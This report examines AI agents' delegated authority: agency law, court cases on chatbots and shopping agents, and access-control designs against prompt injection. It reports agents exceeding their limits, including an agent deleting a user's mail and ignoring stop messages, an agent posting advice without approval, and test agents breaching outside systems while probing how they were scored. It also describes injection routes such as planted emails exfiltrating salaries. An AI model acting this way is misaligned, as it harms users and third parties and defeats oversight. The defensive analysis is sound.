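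### AI in nuclear command

Nuclear weapons already exist, so an AI system could contribute to their use without designing or building one. It would need only a role in detecting attacks, advising leaders or transmitting orders. The danger would come from how the system is deployed, and a less capable model with a direct connection to the launch process could be more dangerous than a far more capable one without it.

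On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need for humans to keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first such statement between the two countries. It is a political commitment with no means of verification, and it does not bind Russia or any other nuclear power.

It also covers only the decision, not the information leaders base it on. The United States had made a broader commitment in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions. But a person in the loop can still have little choice except to trust a system's output.

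In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because the system had reported only a few missiles and a real attack would probably have involved many more. The system could not launch anything itself, but its report could have influenced people who had that power.

An AI system in the same position might produce a detailed and persuasive assessment that explained why the number of missiles was so small. Leaders might have only minutes to decide whether to believe it. The institutional checks that would catch 2,000 false invoices take much longer, and people cannot reverse a launch by refusing to cooperate afterward. A rule that only a human may order a launch is valuable, but it protects against a false warning only if that person also has a source of information independent of the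 AI system and enough time to consult it.

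## Delegated authority and what happens when agents exceed it

Delegated authority is the power granted to an agent to act in a principal's name for some purpose. When the office assistant pays a supplier $1,840, the supplier treats the money as coming from the company, as it would if an accounts clerk had sent it. If a clerk places an order that nobody wanted, the law of agency determines whether the company has to honour it. Courts developed that law for human agents, and parts of it do not fit software.

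### Authority in the law of agency

American courts often follow the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's summary of judge-made agency law. Agency begins when two parties agree that one will act on the other's behalf and under the other's control.

An agent has actual authority to do something if she reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants her to do it. The scope of her authority includes incidental steps that nobody mentioned. A clerk whose job is to pay invoices may phone a supplier to confirm an account number, but she may not take out a loan.

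An agent has apparent authority when the principal's conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent is authorized to act. Suppose a company has let a clerk place orders for years and then privately limits her to $5,000. She orders $8,000 of furniture from a supplier who doesn't know about the limit. She has no actual authority for the order, but the company must still pay the supplier, and it can try to recover the loss from her. A swindler who merely claims to work for the company cannot bind it, because nothing the company did supports his claim.

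Instructions rarely settle every question of scope. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) describes a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user does not say which website to use, what to sell or how to market it. A human agent given this instruction must interpret it as the principal would reasonably want and sometimes has to ask, although a principal who answers every question gains little by delegating.

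An agent also owes a duty of loyalty. She may not profit personally from the principal's transactions, help the other side, compete with the principal or use confidential information for anyone else's purposes. She must pass on facts she knows the principal would want. These duties save the principal from having to prohibit every possible abuse explicitly.

The principal can revoke actual authority at any time. Actual authority also ends if circumstances change so much that the agent should realise the principal would no longer consent. Apparent authority can last longer, because suppliers may keep dealing with a dismissed clerk until they learn she has left. A company that withdraws its AI assistant's right to place orders may therefore need to tell suppliers as well as change the software.

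### Where the rules do not fit software

Under the Restatement, only a person or an organisation with legal capacity can be an agent. Its commentary treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, even if the program malfunctions unexpectedly. Agency law therefore does not apply directly to AI systems, and Kolt uses it as a source of principles.

The gap matters little for contracts with outsiders. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), which lets automated systems form a contract even if no human reviewed the terms. If the office assistant orders $8,000 of furniture, the supplier can argue that the company itself placed the order, using its own software.

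The gap matters more between the company and the assistant. Actual authority depends on what an agent reasonably believes, and the duty to inform depends on what she knows. As Kolt points out, researchers cannot yet reliably establish what a model "knows" or whether it reports that accurately. A court could use as its standard what a competent clerk would have understood from the same instructions. But the assistant, unlike a clerk, cannot lose its job or owe the company money for breaking that standard.

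Kolt considers whether the usual methods of controlling human agents would work on AI agents, and finds problems with each.

- Incentives, such as a share of the profits, assume that the agent wants money. A developer could train a system to value its own resources, but this would create the conflict of interest that agency law exists to control. Many failures also come from a lack of competence, which a bonus does not cure.
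- Monitoring is expensive when an agent works faster than people can read. It is also hard for people to judge work that they delegated because the system does it better. Other AI systems could do the monitoring, but they may fail in the same ways and lead people to trust the arrangement too much.
- Enforcement relies on dismissal, fines, prison or disgrace. Shutting an agent down does stop it, though this may be costly for an organisation that depends on it. The other penalties would not deter a system that values neither money nor freedom.

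Kolt may understate how much incentives and monitoring can be adapted to AI agents. Training changes behaviour, as Anthropic's reduction of its models' blackmail rate shows, even though it is not an incentive in the economist's sense. Software also records its actions more completely than any employee does, and Kolt accepts that researchers can run experiments on AI agents that they could never run on people. The problem with enforcement is harder to solve, because the principal has no one but the developer to recover a loss from.

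The duty of loyalty raises the question of whom an AI agent should be loyal to. In early 2025 Kolt found only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursued anything like their own interests. The blackmail experiments have since added to that evidence, although in artificial settings. A more ordinary conflict arises when the developer's commercial interests differ from the user's. The developer might, for example, use a customer's confidential data to train new models. Kolt would require agents to disclose such conflicts, and considers a presumption of disloyalty, under which a system would have to explain how its actions served the user.

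Perfect loyalty to the user would not be enough either, because an agent that runs an online shop could serve the owner faithfully while charging some customers unfairly high prices. Kolt therefore wants agents to consider a wider range of interests, but leaves open whose should prevail. The office assistant would need more detail to follow such a rule. If it finds that a supplier has undercharged the company by $300, it might leave the error out of its email out of loyalty to the company, or mention it out of fairness to the supplier.

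*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, treats delegation as a problem of system design. Its definition of intelligent delegation includes a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability between parties, each of which may be human or AI. The company can transfer authority to its assistant by giving it a payment tool, but it cannot transfer legal accountability, because an injured employee or supplier cannot sue software. A person or company has to be accountable for the result, however many AI agents work on the task.

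### Who answers for an agent's acts

In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that a customer could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. But under the policy on a page the chatbot linked to, customers could not claim the discount after travelling, and the airline refused to pay.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88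 in damages for negligent misrepresentation.

The decision does not bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information. But the reasoning would be awkward for a company whose assistant sends a false statement from the company's own address. Apparent authority also does not require sophisticated software, as Moffatt believed the chatbot because Air Canada had put it on its website.

A principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends partly on how much control the principal has, which is why companies answer for their employees more often than for independent contractors. Kolt warns that if courts treated AI systems as human agents, operators could have a perverse incentive to give their AI agents more freedom, because doing so might let them escape liability.

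California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a lawsuit that the system autonomously caused the alleged harm. They can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or show that someone else was partly at fault.

AB 316 removes a defense but does not create a new ground for liability. If an AI office assistant sends an employee's sick-leave record to a stranger and the employee sues, the company cannot defend itself by saying that the assistant acted on its own. The employee must still show that the company broke a legal duty, perhaps by giving the assistant access to every staff file when it needed only telephone extensions.

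The company might in turn blame the model's developer, the assistant's vendor or whoever wrote the connector. Kolt calls this the "many hands problem". A court may struggle to decide how much care each of them should have taken when the developer knows how the model behaves but only the company knows which files it connected. Nobody may ever find the stranger who planted the instruction, even if he was most to blame. The company will often be the easiest to sue, because the employee knows who it is and it chose what the assistant could reach.

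### Whether a user's consent covers someone else's site

A company can give its AI assistant access to its own accounts. But if the assistant logs in to a supplier's website to fetch an invoice, it also uses the supplier's computers, and the supplier may object. The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), prohibits intentional access to a computer without authorisation. *Amazon v. Perplexity* concerns whose authorisation counts when an AI agent uses a website.

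Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's account. Amazon tried to block the assistant, demanded that Perplexity stop, and sued in November 2025, alleging that the assistant entered password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent, in breach of Amazon's terms of service.

An earlier ruling supported Amazon's position. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), as Mondaq explains, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a platform can revoke a third party's access even if users have voluntarily shared their passwords. On 9 March 2026 a district court applied similar reasoning to Perplexity. It found that the company's assistant needed Amazon's permission as well as users' permission, and barred the assistant from the site while the case continued.

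The Ninth Circuit lifted that ban on 4 August. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the decision depended on the software's design. The assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the user's machine and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. The user's computer then carries out those instructions. Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's, whereas Power Ventures had caused messages to be sent on Facebook from its own systems.

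The judges concluded that the user, with Perplexity's help, had accessed Amazon. The statute applies to a person who gains access, and the assistant is "a tool, not a person", in a phrase quoted in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026). The court also invoked a rule that judges should read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour. It worried that Amazon's interpretation might expose ordinary users to prosecution for using an AI agent.

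The court found only that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's site at all, so the ruling does not establish that a customer's consent overrides a website's refusal. Amazon can still regulate its users through its terms of service, and it may have other contract or tort claims against Perplexity. Cooley notes that the outcome might differ for an agent with more autonomy, or one whose developer's servers contact the website directly.

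MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* reports that Amazon asked the court to reconsider its August ruling, arguing that the decision weakened website owners' ability to set terms for powerful and potentially destructive agents. On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to block the assistant, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The August ruling therefore stands, and the case returns to the district court. Both decisions concerned a temporary ban, so neither settles whether Perplexity broke the law.

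The distinction between direct and relayed traffic has little to do with Amazon's complaint. Amazon would receive much the same order whether the agent ran on Perplexity's servers or on the customer's laptop, but only the agent on the laptop clearly benefits from the ruling. A developer can therefore reduce its legal risk by rerouting the agent's messages, without making the agent any safer.

The law professor Eric Goldman, in comments added to McCarthy's article, asks what the decision means for users, who may now be the ones exposed to legal liability. In his view, letting a website make any unwelcome visit unlawful would force people to check its terms before doing everyday things online, but denying websites that power would take away a legal tool against hostile traffic, and Amazon had made its objection perfectly clear.

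The CFAA is also of limited use inside a company. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that in *Van Buren v. United States* the Supreme Court distinguished between entering off-limits parts of a computer, which exceeds authorised access, and using permitted information for an improper purpose, which does not. If an employee uses the assistant to read salaries that her own login would not open, she may have entered an off-limits area. If her job already gives her access to those files and she reads them out of spite, she probably has not broken this law, though she may have broken others. The company therefore cannot rely on anti-hacking law to make up for granting access too widely.

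### The confused deputy

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), the programmer Norm Hardy described a fault in a shared computer system. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing records.

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. In one case, a compiler let customers name a file to receive its debugging output, and one customer named the billing file. He had no right to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's rights, so it let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

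Prompt injection often turns an AI agent into a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. For example, a stranger can plant instructions in an email that get an AI office assistant to open staff files he has no right to open. An employee can also misuse the assistant's access, without any hidden text, to learn a colleague's salary.

Hardy's solution was to have the customer supply permission to write to a file along with the file's name. The compiler would then have used the customer's authority to write the debugging output and its own only to write the statistics. If the office assistant worked this way, a stranger's email could never give access to the staff files, because the stranger has no permission to pass on.

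This is harder to arrange for a language model. The compiler received the file name in a separate field, so its programmers could tell which request came from the customer. The assistant's model has no such fields, so the surrounding software has to track who asked for what.

People can be confused deputies too. An accounts clerk who changes a supplier's bank details after receiving a message forged in the finance director's name is using her authority on the forger's behalf. Under agency law, she might have acted with apparent authority towards the bank, and the company could bear the loss even though she believed she was following orders.

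### Authority that shrinks along a chain

An AI agent can divide a task among other agents, sometimes by starting copies of itself. Under the common law, an agent generally may not appoint a sub-agent. Kolt gives two exceptions, which apply when the agent reasonably believes that the principal consents, or when in an emergency she cannot reach the principal and must act to protect the principal's interests. An agent who appoints a sub-agent is responsible to the principal for the sub-agent's actions.

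Most people who use AI agents do not know when a sub-agent starts work, so they often have not really consented to its use. Kolt asks whether an AI agent should be free to hire people for tasks it cannot do itself, and whether sub-agents should report only to the agent that created them or also to the human principal. If they report only to the agent, the principal knows even less about their work than about the agent's own.

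A sub-agent should never hold more authority than the agent that appointed it. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026), a paper from Huawei, calls this narrowing of authority attenuation. If S₀ is the set of actions the company using the assistant may take, S₁ the assistant's scope and S₂ the sub-agent's scope, the rule is S₂ ⊆ S₁ ⊆ S₀. For the $1,840 invoice, the grants might look like this.

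| | Office assistant | Sub-agent for one invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | Up to $5,000 each, to any supplier | $1,840, to one supplier |
| Records | Shared mailbox and all staff files | The invoice and the supplier's details |
| Duration | Until an administrator revokes it | One hour |

An attacker who takes over the sub-agent can at most make a payment that the company already owed. Under the same rule, when the company withdraws all of the assistant's authority, S₁ becomes empty and S₂ must become empty too. A sub-agent that can still pay after that has more authority than the agent that appointed it.

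Ordinary access tokens make this hard. Ibrahim and Li explain that an OAuth token's contents are fixed once a server issues it. In their example, a coding agent hands a job to a ticketing agent on a developer's behalf, and the system needs several nested tokens to represent the chain of delegation. A token may also remain valid after the reason for issuing it no longer applies.

Ibrahim and Li propose treating delegation as a contract whose conditions a computer checks each time the agent acts. A grant of authority might expire after ten seconds, or cover proposals but not budgets. They borrow the idea from contract law, where one party delegates a duty and another performs it for the person it is owed to. The analogy works for the conditions but not for the remedy. When a human contractor fails, the person who delegated the duty can usually bring a claim against the contractor, but an AI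 agent has no assets and has made no legal promise.

Attenuation also limits only what each sub-agent may do alone. If the assistant starts 20 sub-agents, each with its own $5,000 limit, none has more authority than the assistant does, but their total can reach $100,000 unless the whole chain shares one budget. The rule also doesn't stop agents from combining separate permissions harmfully, as in Spera's example of one assistant that reads records and another that sends mail.

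An instruction's meaning can also change as it passes down a chain of agents. Tomašev and colleagues use a term from organisational theory, the "zone of indifference", for the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without thinking. They argue that in current AI systems this range includes nearly everything that safety training and standing instructions do not forbid. If agent A misstates a task slightly, agent B may add its own error and agent C may act on the result, without any of them checking what the person who gave the original instruction wanted.

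Tomašev and colleagues recommend that agents pause when a request seems permissible but ambiguous, and either question the sender or ask a person to verify it. They concede that AI systems tend to agree with whoever instructs them and may be reluctant to object. The pauses also take up people's attention. A manager who can supervise one assistant may be unable to answer questions from 20 sub-agents, and research on human organisations suggests that the right number of subordinates per manager depends on how complex and sensitive the work is. The recommendation therefore makes most sense for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email or deleting a database.

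### Granted access, used wrongly

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described how an OpenClaw agent had deleted messages from her inbox. She had asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. The agent had followed this procedure for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, so the software had to shorten the agent's working text to fit the model's limit. According to Yue, this removed her instruction to wait.

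Yue noticed the deletions herself and sent messages from her phone telling the agent to stop, but it carried on. She had to run to the computer it was working on to end the program. She later called the episode a beginner's mistake. She was using a widely available agent for ordinary personal purposes, and the account is her own.

The agent's account allowed it to delete mail, and the only restriction was a sentence telling it not to. Yue had given it access to the whole inbox but, in terms of agency law, actual authority only to make suggestions. A human assistant who received her messages would have known at once that she had revoked even that authority. For an AI agent, revocation may take effect only when someone disables the account or stops the program, so an organisation needs to know in advance how to do both.

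The agent's weeks of success on the test inbox were also weak evidence of how it would behave on the real one. It may have been just as likely to follow its instructions in both inboxes while it had them, but only the real inbox was large enough to trigger the step that removed them. A company that tests an assistant on a few sample invoices could also trust the results too much.

### Advice that people carried out

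In March 2026 The Information reported an internal data exposure at Meta, which the company confirmed. An employee had asked a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer asked an AI agent to analyse it. The agent posted an answer there without the engineer's approval. The employee followed the advice, and for about two hours engineers could access a large amount of company and user data that they had no authority to see. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity level and said that nobody had mishandled user data.

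This also happened in ordinary deployment. The agent exceeded its authority by posting, but it could not have opened the data itself. The employee used her or his own access to do that, like the clerk who follows a forged instruction, although nobody at Meta was trying to deceive anyone. Limiting the agent's permissions would have stopped it from posting the answer, but the answer would still have been wrong, and the engineer might have approved it and the employee might have followed it.

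People judge a colleague's advice partly by what they know of her experience, and she has reason to be careful because others will remember her mistakes. An AI agent may write just as confidently about a system it has misunderstood. Meta pointed out that the employee knew the answer came from a bot, and colleagues can give bad advice too. The most helpful safeguard would have been a second check before anyone changed who could see sensitive data, whether the suggestion came from a person or an AI agent.

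### Break-ins during tests

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out during a hacking evaluation. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

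METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them. OpenAI moved to contain the agents and later paused some of its training for two weeks. In September, a US senator opened an inquiry.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, some dating back to April. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, had released software that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic reported a fourth incident in September. By then it had halted its external hacking evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

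These incidents show that containment can fail even at companies that specialise in AI. Both developers believed that their tests were separate from the outside world, but in each case the separation failed. In the Hugging Face case, the victim disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. The incidents are poor evidence of how often an office assistant would break into another company's systems, because the developers had given their agents hacking tasks, which an ordinary business would not do.

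In September the UK AI Security Institute reported controlled tests in a fully simulated network, with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off. An early version of GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

In OpenAI's own exercises, by contrast, Sol had often tried to attack the surrounding security infrastructure and Astra never had. The two sets of tests measured different behaviour under different conditions, so neither shows how likely a model is to stay within its authority in general. A company that read only one set of results could choose the wrong model.

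The break-ins also raise a different legal question from *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Perplexity's users had chosen to shop on Amazon, and their own computers contacted the site. No customer directed the agents in the July attack, and OpenAI was running them itself, so it is much more likely than Perplexity to count as the one who gained access. But the CFAA requires intentional access, and OpenAI could argue that it never meant its agents to leave the test. A negligence claim would not require proof of that intent. If California law applied, AB 316 would prevent OpenAI from arguing in its defense that the agents had acted autonomously, and the main question would be whether it had taken reasonable care to contain them.

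## Access controls that work outside the model

The only instruction telling Summer Yue's agent to wait for her approval was a sentence in its working text. The software cut that sentence to save space, and the agent deleted her mail. An organisation can instead put such a limit in the code that carries out an agent's requests. The limit then applies regardless of what text the model has processed, as long as every request passes through that code.

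### Instructions and checks

Before running a tool for the office assistant's model, the software can check the model's request against a rule. If the rule forbids payments above $5,000 and the model requests one of $8,000, the software does not run the payment function. An attacker who gets the model to treat the limit as lifted still can't get that payment through, because the check does not involve the model.

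Security engineers call the place where software makes this comparison a policy enforcement point. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, argue that a prompt cannot serve as one, because a model follows instructions only with some probability, nobody can prove how it will respond to every possible input, and it leaves no record of a decision to allow or refuse. They accept that training models to prioritise a user's instructions over text in a document makes unauthorised requests rarer, but they treat such training as a first filter and leave the final decision to outside checks.

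Companies also sell filters that scan incoming text for planted instructions. Willison (2025) complains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that vendors boast of catching "95% of attacks", which he considers a failing grade in web security. If a filter caught each malicious email independently with probability 0.95, the chance that at least one of 20 got past it would be 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The model might still ignore that email, but the calculation also leaves out that a determined attacker would learn from each failure. A payment limit works even if the attack goes undetected.

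The best place for a check depends on the information it needs. A check beside the model can use the task and the conversation, but a sub-agent that reaches the mail tool by another route bypasses it. A check at the mail server covers every message sent through that server, but it receives only a valid credential and an address, so it cannot check whether an employee asked for the message. A sandbox, which restricts the files and network connections a program can use, can stop a command that wipes a disk but cannot check whether an email belongs to the task. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend several layers of controls.

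### Least privilege at five levels

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder wrote that every program and user should have only the privileges needed for the job. They also wanted systems to check every access, a principle they called complete mediation. An administrator can list the privileges of a payroll program once, because the program always does the same things. An agent chooses its steps as it works, so developers are tempted to give it broad access at the start.

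Surapani and colleagues apply least privilege to agents at five levels. For the supplier's $1,840 invoice, the company could set them as follows.

| Level | What the software limits | The $1,840 invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tools | Which tools the model can request at all | Mailbox search, order lookup and payment, but not staff records |
| This call | Whether the current step requires the tool | Payment only after the invoice matches an order |
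| Arguments | The details of the request | $1,840, to the account on the company's supplier list |
| Data returned | How much of the result reaches the model | A confirmation number, but not the company's bank balance |
| Sub-agents | What authority the agent can pass on | This one payment |

A company that relied on access controls at one level would miss problems that controls at another could catch. Suppose an employee asks an AI assistant who manages a department. Hiding the staff records tool from the assistant would protect salaries, but the assistant could not answer. Limiting the data that the tool returns would allow the lookup and remove the salary and home address before the model receives the file.

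Two research systems automate parts of access control. Progent checks every tool call against written rules about tool names and arguments. AgenTRIM deals with tools whose descriptions do not match what they do. It works out each tool's real functions from its code and past behaviour, then limits which tools the agent may use at each step.

Ordinary practice is far less strict. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a study of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub, 99.8% of which had more privileges than they needed. It also describes a coding assistant that has to summarise one project's open problem reports. The assistant needs two read-only tools for that project, but a common type of GitHub access token would give it about 40 tools, 16 of which can change things, in every project its user can open. An attacker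 has reportedly used text planted in a public project to make such an agent read private projects and publish their contents.

A token restricted to reading one project would have prevented that attack. But the user's next task might be to repair a failing program, which requires permission to change code. Models also do not reliably choose the narrower tool. Parkinson and colleagues cite tests of 11 agents across 544 scenarios, in which six agents picked a tool with unnecessary privileges more than 30% of the time.

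### Limits on totals

A large loss is possible even with all five levels in place. The company's limit is $5,000 per invoice, but the software checks each payment separately, so it would approve 40 invoices at the limit in one day, for a total of $200,000.

Suppose the company usually pays about $30,000 a day and adds a daily limit of $40,000. The assistant can then lose at most $40,000 for each day that passes before anyone notices. If an accountant checks the bank statement once a week, the worst case over five working days falls from $1 million to $200,000. If she checks every day, it falls to $40,000. The company may have to raise the limit on unusually busy days, and a careful thief could stay just below it.

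To apply a total limit, the software must keep a record of earlier payments. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes, among other systems, *Bounded Agents*, which keeps a session's history and budgets and rejects forbidden combinations of actions. Its guarantee assumes that the software handles requests one at a time. If the assistant has $2,000 left for the day and two sub-agents each request $1,840, software that checks both requests before recording either will approve both and exceed the limit by $1,680.

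Totals are harder to set for information. The company could limit the assistant to opening ten staff files a day, so that copying all 400 would take 40 days. But a count of files does not measure what someone can work out from them. An assistant that may read calendars, locations, mail and contacts might infer a relationship that none of those sources reveals alone. Surapani and colleagues rated ten families of controls against seven requirements, and found that each limits what an agent can learn by combining sources only partly, if at all. The ratings are their own judgement and cover only the papers they reviewed, so a more effective control may exist.

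### Private data, untrusted text and outside communication

Spera proves that safe permissions can be unsafe together, but the proof does not identify which combinations a company should avoid. Willison names one that allows data theft, the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and outside communication, and advises people who assemble their own sets of tools to avoid it entirely. When researchers demonstrate such a theft in a commercial product, the vendor usually closes the route the data took out, but no vendor can do this when a customer has combined tools from several companies.

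Data can leak by many routes besides email, including a tool that loads pictures from the web. An attacker could plant instructions for the model to load a picture from an address that ends with an employee's salary, then read the salary in the log of the server that received the request.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's warning into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should be able to do at most two of three things in one session: process untrustworthy inputs, access sensitive systems or private data, and change something or communicate externally. The third is broader than Willison's version because it also covers payments and deletions. To follow the rule, the company could remove any one of the three from its office assistant.

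| Property removed | What the assistant would still do | What the company would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy inputs | Handle mail from trusted senders | Help with mail from strangers, including new customers |
| Sensitive data and systems | Answer anyone's general questions | Payments and questions about staff |
| Changes and outside communication | Read everything and prepare drafts | Automatic sending and paying |

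Paying invoices, though, seems to require all three, because the assistant reads a message from outside, uses the bank account and moves money. In such cases Meta requires supervision, through either a person's approval or another reliable way to validate the action. For routine invoices, the software could compare the amount and account number with an order an employee entered earlier, and a person would need to review only the mismatches.

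An agent's configuration can also change during a session. In Meta's example, an agent searches the internet and then permanently loses the ability to communicate externally before it accesses internal systems. The change has to be permanent because the web text stays in the agent's context, and any instruction planted there could take effect later.

Parkinson and colleagues propose enforcing the rule in the service that issues an agent's credentials. An agent starts with little authority and draws on a budget to get more. They suggest a basic deduction of 1 unit for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The deduction also rises with s = 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of a forbidden combination of three properties that the session would hold. With one property, s is 1.5, and with two it is 3. With all three, φ = 1 and the formula has no finite value, so the service refuses the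 request. Properties stay with the session even after the agent gives up the access, since it may already have read the private data.

The prices are meant to help the agent's planning software choose the less powerful of two tools. Parkinson and colleagues note that an agent has no inherent reason to save its budget, so the designer must give it one. They have not tested the proposal, and whether models would use the prices well is an open question. The refusal of forbidden combinations is safer to rely on because it does not depend on how the model responds to prices.

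Meta says that its rule does not protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, but the rule can still reduce the harm from some mistakes. Yue's agent could read mail from strangers, see her private messages and delete them, so under the rule the software would have blocked each deletion until she approved it.

### Tracking where data came from

The Rule of Two forbids an agent from combining all three properties, even when most uses of the combination are harmless. A finer control allows the combination but restricts which data can affect which actions. CaMeL, a 2025 design, determines the sequence of actions from the user's request alone. As Surapani and colleagues explain, a custom interpreter then runs that sequence, so text the system reads later cannot change the steps even if it influences a model's output.

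Suppose an employee asks the office assistant to find a supplier's latest invoice and mail the total to the company's accountant. With this kind of design, the process would run roughly as follows.

1. A model that has received only the employee's request writes a short program. The program searches the mailbox, extracts the total, looks up the accountant's address in the staff directory and sends the message.
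2. The interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and labels each value with its source. The address gets the label "staff directory" and the invoice gets "outside email".
3. To extract the total, the interpreter passes the email to a model that has no tools. If the email contains an instruction to send staff files to a stranger, this model may return nonsense, but it cannot call a tool or add a line to the program.
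4. The total keeps the label "outside email", because it came from one.
5. Before sending, the interpreter compares the labels with the company's rules. The recipient's address came from the directory, so the message goes out.

The worst the supplier's email can do here is give a wrong total. The risk would be greater if the employee had asked the assistant to pay the invoice, because a forged email could supply a thief's account number. The program would then run as planned and pay the thief. To prevent this, the company needs a rule that account numbers must come from its own supplier list, which the interpreter can enforce using the labels.

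Labels can also help when the agent plans as it goes. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains an instruction to send the user's salary to an outside address. The model follows this instruction and requests the salary from the personnel system. The software blocks the request because the task covers only that week's calendar and the request derives from untrusted text. It blocks the outgoing email for similar reasons, and it can block both without recognising the invitation as malicious. It then records both decisions so that the user can review them.

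Zhou and Zhang describe several recent systems that apply similar ideas. ToolFence checks where sensitive arguments, such as an account number, came from and whether calls stay within a budget. VIGIL checks the order of events and how values pass from one tool call to the next. Prudentia gives the agent's planner labels that state how it may handle data, so it can choose a plan that needs fewer approvals. Zhou and Zhang also separate information from authority, so a document may supply facts for a report but cannot authorize sending the report to someone else.

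These designs give up some flexibility. A program written before the assistant opens the mailbox cannot easily handle an employee's request to "do whatever this customer asks", because the steps depend on untrusted text. Labels also become less useful when a model summarises many documents. The software may refuse nearly every use of a summary that inherits all its sources' restrictions, but removing those restrictions can leak private data. Surapani and colleagues list tracking information through summaries and long-term memory as an unsolved problem.

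Researchers often compare such defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents ordinary tasks and plants instructions in some of the data they read. A security score is informative only alongside the share of tasks completed, since an agent that refused every task would never be hijacked. Surapani and colleagues object that benchmarks usually count how often attacks succeed without measuring how much harm they could do, so ten leaked meeting times would count the same as ten fraudulent payments.

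### Identity, short-lived credentials and revocation

All of these checks depend on linking a request to the right agent and person. If the office assistant uses the finance manager's login, the bank records the assistant's payments as hers. The company should therefore give the assistant its own identity and record who asked for each task. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is allowed to take there.

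Existing products do part of this. According to Surapani and colleagues, Amazon's Bedrock Agents service checks every call and can trace it to the agent's assigned role, but the credential does not identify the person the agent acted for. They also cite a 2026 survey by the company Strata and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person across all their systems.

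A permanent API key works for anyone who copies it. A service can instead issue a credential when a step requires one and let it expire soon afterwards, so that a thief who finds it the next day cannot use it. The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol supports a related method, in which the assistant starts with a narrow permission and requests a wider one only when an operation needs it. The assistant must prove its identity to get any credential, and the proof it uses should give access only to the service that issues credentials, so that it does not become another permanent key.

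A token's expiry time is a poor match for the length of a task. A one-hour token for a two-minute payment leaves 58 minutes for someone to misuse it, while a long task may outlast its token. Surapani and colleagues want permissions to end when the task does. They also recommend a fresh approval whenever someone adds a tool or a tool's description changes, because either can widen what the agent can do without any change to its own code.

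Revocation is more complicated when several people use one agent. VERA, another system that Zhou and Zhang describe, treats each grant of authority as a link in a graph, so a user can withdraw one without cutting off others who have granted authority independently. The company should also suspend or retire an agent's identity instead of deleting it, because investigators may need its records.

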